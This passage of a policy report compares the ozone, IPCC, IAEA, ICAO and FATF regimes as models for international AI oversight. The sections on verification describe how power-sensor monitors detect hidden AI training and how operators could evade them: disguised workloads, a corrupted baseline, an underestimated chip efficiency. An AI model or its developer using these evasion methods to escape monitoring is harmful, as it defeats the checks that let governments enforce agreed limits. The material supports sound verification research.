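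Governments could also act quickly on what they learned. The treaty lets them tighten limits on the chemicals it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of both developed and developing members. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, after the first assessments, governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

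This suggests that a report's speed matters less than whether anyone has to make a decision when it arrives. The ozone panels report to governments that meet every year and can change binding limits, while the Scientific Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which has no such power.

The ozone technology panel may be the most useful part to copy. The Scientific Panel found little evidence about how well AI governance instruments work. A separate group could compare safeguards such as isolated test environments, automated monitoring and limits on what agents may access, and report each one's cost and failure rate. The group would need engineers from AI companies, just as the ozone panel needed experts from the chemical and refrigeration industries, so it would also need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

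But ozone was an easier problem in several ways. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and some of them could earn money from the substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance from outside by measuring the air. In 2018, for example, measurements revealed unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure what a private AI model can do.

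### Proposals for a climate-style panel on AI

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and colleagues proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman led the AI company Inflection at the time, and Schmidt had formerly led Google. They wanted independent experts to report regularly on what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and what was likely to come next. Like the IPCC's experts, the panel's would review other people's research. The group wanted scientists, not diplomats, to lead the panel, so they borrowed the IPCC's way of reviewing research more than its system of government approval.

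In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin School and other institutions doubted that one body could do everything. They argued that deep government involvement makes findings more legitimate but slows the work. They recommended that the UN produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved as they are at the IPCC, and that independent scientists write a separate, narrower report every year on the risks of advanced AI.

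Governments now have two reports, though these differ somewhat from the two proposed. The International AI Safety Report closely resembles the proposed annual report. The Scientific Panel has the breadth that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN, but it also reports every year and limits government involvement. The UN therefore gained speed and independence but gave up much of the political commitment that was the main reason for involving it.

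Governments could have a say in the Scientific Panel's reports without a veto. They could comment on a draft in writing, and the Panel could publish the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does after its second review. This would not commit governments to the findings, but it would make it harder for them to object later that they had not been consulted.

### Which objections do annual reports answer?

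Critics of using the IPCC as a model argue that AI changes too fast for it. At the slower end of the Scientific Panel's estimate, the length of software tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months. Even at that rate, the change between two reports on the IPCC's schedule would be very large.

| Body | Time between main reports | Line-by-line approval by governments | Growth in task length over that time, if it doubles every seven months |
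|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | One year | No | About 3-fold |
| IPBES | About three years | Yes | About 35-fold |
| Ozone panels | Up to four years | No | About 120-fold |
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Yes | More than 1,200-fold |

The trend may not continue for that long, but a six-year-old report would be useless as a guide to current models. Publishing reports annually largely solves this problem, and thematic briefs help between reports.

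A report can be produced quickly and still be properly reviewed. The two IPCC reviews normally take at least 16 weeks together, longer than the three months or so in which the Scientific Panel wrote its Preliminary Report. A full year leaves room for both reviews and about 36 weeks for everything else. From 2027 onwards, lack of time will therefore be a weaker reason for publishing an annual report without outside review.

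Annual reports do much less to address the problem of companies holding key data. Climate scientists can use data from satellites, weather stations and ice cores, much of which public institutions make available. Industry also funds much of the research in AI, which, as Oweke points out, skews it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that reviews this research annually will repeat its gaps in each report.

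IPCC authors may use unpublished material only if they justify including it and experts and reviewers can see it. Applying this rule to company evidence would help the Scientific Panel somewhat, because developers who wanted the panel to rely on their internal tests would have to show those tests to outside reviewers.

Experts today disagree more about the dangers of AI than about climate change, but that is a reason to describe the evidence carefully rather than to wait. The IPCC did not start with agreement either. In its first report, in 1990, it expected that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. By 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

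The comparison with climate is only partly reassuring, because climate scientists came to agree as temperature records grew longer and models improved, and nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. If the Scientific Panel publishes the range of experts' estimates each year, its reports can show whether those estimates are converging, but they cannot resolve a disagreement about events that have never happened. Some narrower questions, such as whether a particular safeguard stops an agent from leaving its test environment, are easier to settle but require access to the systems.

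## Could a UN agency inspect AI as the nuclear agency inspects reactors?

Scientific panels can review only what others publish or choose to show them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter nuclear plants and take measurements, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. People who want stronger international control of AI therefore often propose an "IAEA for AI". Whether that could work depends on how closely chips and AI models resemble uranium and plutonium.

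### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in 1957. It tasked the agency with spreading peaceful nuclear technology and ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. The checks for this second aim are called safeguards. The agency also administers a separate treaty on reporting nuclear accidents.

A country must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency before inspectors can enter, because the Statute alone does not give them access. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that, in exchange, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament.

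Safeguards then work in five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities.
2. Inspectors visit and compare the declaration with what they find.
3. Operators record every movement of material, and the state reports the changes to the agency.
4. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.
5. Each year the agency states what it can conclude about the country.

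This system focused on material that governments declared, so a government could hide a second programme elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to join. Those that do must declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

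By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA. During 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The protocol greatly affects what the agency can conclude. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* reports the agency's findings for the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol that year. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking into possible undeclared activity.

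When inspectors find a violation by a state, the Director General informs the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, call on it to correct the violation, and report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance to the state and recommend that the General Conference, where all member states meet, suspend its membership rights. Neither the Board nor the General Conference can impose economic sanctions or force entry to a building.

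The agency does this work with modest resources. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of just over €400 million a year. It spends more than €150 million of that on safeguards, or roughly €120,000 for each facility or location.

### Accounting for plutonium

Inspectors check a plant's plutonium much as an auditor checks a shop's stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

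Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left. If inspectors measure 527 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg. A gap of 3 kg is well below that and may not be a real loss, since plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

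Measurement error determines how much a thief could take unnoticed. If the typical error in this plant's balance is 2 kg and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should raise an alarm at about 3.3 kg. A theft of 8 kg would almost certainly trigger it. But a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kg a year. A 1% error there is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an annual balance could easily miss the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors therefore take stock more often at such plants and rely heavily on seals and cameras.

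### What happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq let inspectors check its declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s, and they found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave them much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting for years. They then dismantled the programme, but only because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The inspectors could not make governments act on that finding, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month. Their own searches found no revived programme either.

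In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration almost at once. Samples they took in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board reported the case to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production for several years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but they did not make North Korea disarm.

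In Iran, the current case, inspectors visited three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each, the IAEA told its Board in June 2025. That month the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, according to an IAEA (2026) report.

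Iran then held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In November 2025, the IAEA reported that inspectors had returned under a September agreement, but only to facilities the attacks had spared. By March 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check the enriched uranium for more than eight months and could no longer give assurances about it. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable, according to another IAEA report. All field checks stopped in February 2026, and by June the IAEA had carried out only one more, at the Bushehr power plant.

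The Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran are back in effect, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025), though Russia and China dispute this. Either way, the resolutions have not restored inspectors' access to the damaged sites.

These are the agency's hardest cases, and they make its record look worse than it is. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and opened its records in 1993, and inspectors confirmed that the programme had ended. In most countries safeguards attract little attention, although nobody can know how many governments would have built a bomb without them. Inspections work best when a government wants to prove that it is keeping its promises. Inspectors can sometimes expose a government that is hiding something, but other states have to decide how to respond.

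### Chips can be counted, models can be copied

An AI inspectorate would most likely start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, some of which gets stuck in a plant's pipes and has to be estimated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An inspectorate could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

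Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

A missing chip matters more if a given number of chips could train a dangerous model quickly. Developers measure training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that would ban training above a set limit, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷.

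If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ and would need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to complete 10²⁶ operations. The assumed rate per chip is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. This is slightly cautious, because developers commonly reach about 50% in training, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The table applies the same calculation to other sites and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how visible each would be from space if nobody tried to hide it.

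| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 79 years | No, fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary building |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 289 days | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations looks enforceable by this measure, because any single site that could break it within a year would need close to 8,000 chips and would be fairly conspicuous. A limit of 10²⁴ operations does not look enforceable, because a thousand chips in an unremarkable building could exceed it in a month. Deliberate concealment makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

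Inspectors could also arrive too late. A site with 100,000 chips takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so monthly inspections could miss a model's training entirely. At a nuclear plant, late inspectors can still see that material is missing, because stealing 8 kg of plutonium reduces the stock by 8 kg. Copying a trained model leaves the original and all the chips in place. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, can fit on one or two ordinary hard drives.

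Counting chips and operations misses several other things:

- **Training spread over many sites.** Inspectors could exempt a data centre that is too small for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may let developers combine many such sites.
- **Cheaper training.** If the computing cost of training keeps falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, an equally capable model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four.
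- **Changes after training.** A developer can give an existing model new abilities, or remove its safeguards, with a small fraction of the original computing.
- **The model's behaviour.** Two training runs of the same size can produce a harmless model and a dangerous one.

The last point is the most fundamental difference from nuclear safeguards. Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous in anyone's hands, so measuring the material largely measures the danger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent measure, and that without one an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form but lack the knowledge it relies on. Baker and colleagues make the related point that inspectors might prove a model stayed under an agreed limit, but somebody else would have to show that the limit makes the world safer.

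### What inspectors could verify now

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for, since the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power has many more legitimate uses than fissile material.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of chips over several months. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The other three depend on technology inside or next to the chips.

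| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips during site visits | Usable now | Inspectors must know about the site |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | A government can pick loyal staff and tell each of them very little |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Other states may not trust what one agency reports |
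| Sensors that measure a chip's power use | Works in small experiments | Needs physical access, and nobody has shown that it works across a large data centre |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Mostly designs | Both sides must trust the device |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist for other purposes | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |

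Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The methods that depend on people are simpler, and large AI projects employ hundreds of people who might notice a violation. But whistleblowing is dangerous in a country where the government is breaking the agreement. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest having many employees visit an office the inspectors control, so nobody can tell who reported something.

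Power measurement has advanced the most in the past year. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that software could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work. Two experiments have since begun to test this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one advanced Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. They then disguised training in four ways. An improved version caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule written for that kind of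 training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every possible trick. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is impressive for a single chip, but at the same false-alarm rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms that come from only a few chips, because a large training run uses thousands at once, but Kimpson's experiment did not test this.

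Kimpson also found that the method can fail undetected. Inspectors must first record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal. North Korea's false declaration in 1992 was a similar attempt to corrupt the baseline, and inspectors exposed it by comparing physical samples with the paperwork. AI inspectors would need a comparable independent check.

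Power measurements could also support a balance like the one for plutonium. Inspectors would estimate how many operations a site performed in a month and subtract the work its operator declared. The estimate would be inexact, and at a large site even a small error matters. Suppose inspectors assume that 100,000 chips run at 40% of their theoretical maximum, but the operator has reached 50%. The operator could use the difference to complete 10²⁶ undeclared operations in about 116 days. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that inspectors assume a high but achievable efficiency and help honest operators reach it.

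### Who has called for a nuclear-style agency

The idea became prominent in 2023. That May, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how companies release them, but would leave less capable systems alone. The following month, António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also lists academics, governments and the Pope as early supporters.

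Researchers have since worked out more detailed versions of the idea. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the IAEA, along with the treaty that bans chemical weapons, which also has an inspectorate, as the two strongest precedents for binding limits on AI computing. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), however, most analyses of the idea stress how different AI and nuclear technology are, and several recommend borrowing functions from many institutions instead of copying one.

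Guterres's latest proposal is less specific than his first. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to start talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but the list does not mention a new agency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Either an inspectorate or a network of national institutes could provide independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for either.

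Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN chief, has also compared AI to nuclear weapons. A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated, did so in an interview reported in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), A-Baki says that the United States and China must reach an agreement on AI, but does not propose an agency or explain who would check that they kept to it.

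### Objections and replies

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because verification is "technically practically impossible". His reasons are that developers keep their most advanced work secret, AI has a vast number of users, and it spreads quickly into both civilian and military systems (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

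Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and the objection is very strong against a ban on all dangerous uses of AI, because no inspectorate could watch every computer that runs a downloaded model. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would be much easier to check, because those runs need big sites, a lot of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Even so, checking them may not be possible yet, since the technical methods have so far worked only in small experiments.

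A second objection is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that nuclear safeguards started small. The first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states accepted intrusive inspections much later. An AI agency could likewise begin with a register of large data centres and voluntary visits. But nuclear safeguards took four decades to get from the Statute to the Additional Protocol, and if training keeps getting cheaper, large data centres may remain a good sign of danger for only a few more years.

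Others object that the IAEA has failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* responds that most assessments judge the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. The record supports a more limited claim. The agency has become good at detecting violations, especially since 1997, but it has never been able to stop a determined government by itself. An AI agency would need more power than the IAEA has to halt a dangerous project.

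An AI agency would also need to offer states something in return for accepting inspections. States accept nuclear safeguards partly to get civilian nuclear technology, but most can already buy AI services or download models without promising anything. Access to advanced chips or to markets could serve as the incentive instead. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before selling their products, according to allAfrica. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that states, not the IAEA, control exports of nuclear goods. An AI agency would depend on the same few chip-producing countries to supply chips to states that comply and withhold them from those that do not.

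Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A nuclear inspector who weighs plutonium learns little of commercial value, but an AI inspector with access to a company's computers might be able to copy its most valuable model. Sensors outside the chip reduce this risk because they record power use rather than the model itself. For closer checks, Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides guard together. Software there could analyse confidential data and report only whether the operator kept the rules, but nobody has yet built such a centre for this purpose.

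The hardest objection concerns which countries the agency would inspect. The NPT puts the main burden on states without nuclear weapons. NEI Magazine reports that the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not open all their facilities to the IAEA. That makes some sense when the aim is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but the most dangerous AI models will probably appear first in the United States or China. An agency that inspected every country except the leaders in AI would miss the sites that matter most, and other governments would have good reason to resent it.

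Rival powers have accepted inspections of their weapons before. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. The two governments negotiated these inspections directly, without the IAEA, because each wanted proof of what the other was doing. The inspectors were also counting large objects that could not be copied, an advantage that an agreement on AI would not have.

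## Could a UN body audit governments instead of companies?

An international inspector in an AI laboratory might learn secrets that the laboratory's government wants to keep from its rivals. Some researchers therefore propose leaving company inspections to national regulators. An international body would set minimum standards, each government would apply them to the companies in its territory, and the body would audit the governments.

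The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialized agency with 193 members, already audits governments. It checks whether each member's aviation regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to license airlines properly, but does not license airlines itself.

### How aviation standards become national rules

The ICAO Council's 36 elected member states adopt safety standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments can approve a rule for all 193 ICAO members. According to EU Monitor, a standard binds every member once it takes effect, unless a majority register their disapproval. Governments therefore don't have to ratify each standard as they would a treaty.

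Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, also lets a state keep a different rule if it finds a standard impracticable or considers its own rule necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately. A country could, for example, keep its own limits on air traffic controllers' working hours, as long as it told ICAO how they differed from the standard. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that the duty to notify does not extend to recommended practices.

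Many states are bad at reporting such differences. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. About 80% have trouble publishing the significant ones in their official handbook for pilots and airlines.

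The process is also slow. ICAO, which manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, typically takes about two years to adopt a new one.

### How ICAO scores a government

ICAO began its audit programme in 1999, after fatal accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and then calculate a score:

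score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with no aircraft manufacturers, for example, can skip the questions about aircraft design. If 600 questions apply to it and the auditors mark 412 as satisfactory, it scores 68.7%, which was the world average at the end of 2024.

The questions cover eight elements of a regulator's work, and ICAO reports how the average for each has changed.

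| Element | World average, 2014 | World average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Organisation and funding of the regulator | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

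Governments score best on having a law and worst on getting problems fixed. Scores on the first five elements, which prepare a regulator for its work, rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, while scores on the last three, which cover the work itself, rose by less than 4.

Anyone can compare countries' scores by category on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page. ICAO can also issue a "significant safety concern" if auditors find that a regulator may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic services properly.

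ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can bar its planes from their airspace. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a country's regulator falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

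### What happened to Thailand

Thailand's score fell from 80% in 2005 to about 34% in 2015, according to Farice and Tayyab's *Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand* (2024), a study for ICAO's internal oversight office. The auditors recorded 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns, according to *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019), a news item from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand.

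The FAA then moved Thailand to its lower safety rating, Category 2. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. For almost ten years, Thai airlines could not launch or expand services to the United States, including by selling seats on a partner airline's flights.

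Thailand had a strong incentive to reform. Farice and Tayyab cite an estimate that air transport and spending by tourists who arrived by air made up about 15.5% of its economy in 2019. The government split its aviation department into a regulator, CAAT, and a separate body for airports. CAAT then worked with foreign experts to recertify the country's airlines.

| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
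| 2005 | Audit | 80% |
| 2015 | Audit, followed by ICAO's warning and the FAA's downgrade | 34.28% |
| 2017 | ICAO confirms that Thailand has resolved the safety concern | 41.18% |
| 2019 | Score after a further ICAO visit | 65.07% |
| April 2025 | The FAA restores the top rating | About 62% |
| September 2025 | ICAO completes a full audit | 88.03% |

The FAA kept its restriction for more than seven years after ICAO withdrew its most serious warning, because each government decides for itself which airlines to admit. According to Thailand.go.th's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025*, the new US rating will help Thai airlines expand to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, so the FAA's judgement apparently matters well beyond the United States.

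The final score also depends partly on preparation. In a paper for other aviation authorities, Thailand (2026) describes mock interviews, a command centre for handling the auditors' requests, and a folder of evidence for each question with the relevant passages highlighted. Such preparation is legitimate, but it favours regulators that are good at documenting their work.

New Zealand scored 70.05% in 2025, 18 points below Thailand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026), ICAO emphasised that the result did not indicate unsafe conditions. The gap therefore doesn't show that flying is safer in Thailand.

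New Zealand's last full audit had been in 2006. ICAO carried out about 40 audits from 2022 to 2024, not counting narrower checks, and at that rate it would need more than 14 years to audit all its members. Six states have never had an audit. ICAO compares results for 89 repeat audits from the past decade, and in 39 of them the state scored lower than before, by an average of 15 points. Oversight can evidently deteriorate a good deal between audits, and Farice and Tayyab conclude that infrequent audits make it harder to detect problems in time.

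Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though air traffic has grown. ICAO gives its audits some of the credit, along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the audits.

### How the grey list works without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not part of the UN and has no founding treaty, so its recommendations are not legally binding. Experts from other countries assess each country in what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation. They examine its laws and 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

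The FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the government has agreed to fix them, and on its "black list" if the government does not cooperate. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions on payments. But a foreign bank that handles payments for banks in a listed country faces more checks and a greater risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it may charge those banks more or stop serving them.

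Governments change their laws to stay off the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list. South Africa amended several laws in December 2022, hoping to avoid being listed. The FATF still listed the country two months later because it also wanted evidence of investigations and prosecutions. It removed South Africa from the list in October 2025.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated the cost of grey-listing in two ways. They first compared the money flowing into and out of listed countries with the amounts expected without the listing, using machine learning to choose which economic conditions to account for. They then looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision, since slower economic trends would not cause a jump on that date.

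Inflows of bank money and other capital fell by an amount equal to 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly economic output. A country that produces $100 billion a quarter would receive $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less. The second method gave a similar result, a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks take longer to rebuild relationships than to end them.

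Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. Several older studies found little or no effect, which Lagarda and Verastegui attribute partly to those studies' use of annual data, which can hide a sudden change. But their own study measures financial pressure, not whether grey-listing reduces money laundering.

Poorer states have good reason to complain about the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance at real economic cost. The FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States gave its rules on company ownership the lowest rating, yet the United States has never been on the list. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that the least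 developed countries normally avoid listing unless they pose a significant risk. That should make the burden fairer, but the threat of listing still works best against countries that foreign banks can leave without losing much business.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying this approach to civilian AI. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in four steps:

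1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each government writes the standards into its laws and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The organisation checks the laws and the regulator's ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

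Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that governments require a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies that train such models and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences.

Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification to stop governments from free-riding on others' enforcement. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries could then lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

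| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, UN specialized agency | No treaty, outside the UN | Left open |
| Result of an audit | Published score | Published evaluation, possible listing | Certificate granted or refused |
| Main source of pressure | Governments that restrict airlines | Banks and investors | Governments that restrict trade in AI and chips |

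Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN, because the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. They also consider an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would probably rather answer to its own government than to foreign inspectors. But auditing governments instead of companies would also suit governments, which could keep their companies' secrets at home.

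### Are the standards ready?

Auditors need something definite to check. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described an attempt to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records that even "transparency" caused problems. Ahmed said that a standard from the International Organization for Standardization requires a model to be explainable, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore meet one requirement and fail the other.

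Costa Rica proposed at the same session that governments agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the Global Dialogue meets again in 2027. It saw these as steps towards governments recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates. Governments therefore have yet to agree on shared terms.

AI standards could also be outdated by the time they are adopted. ICAO takes two years to adopt a standard. At the pace the Scientific Panel estimates, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 in that time.

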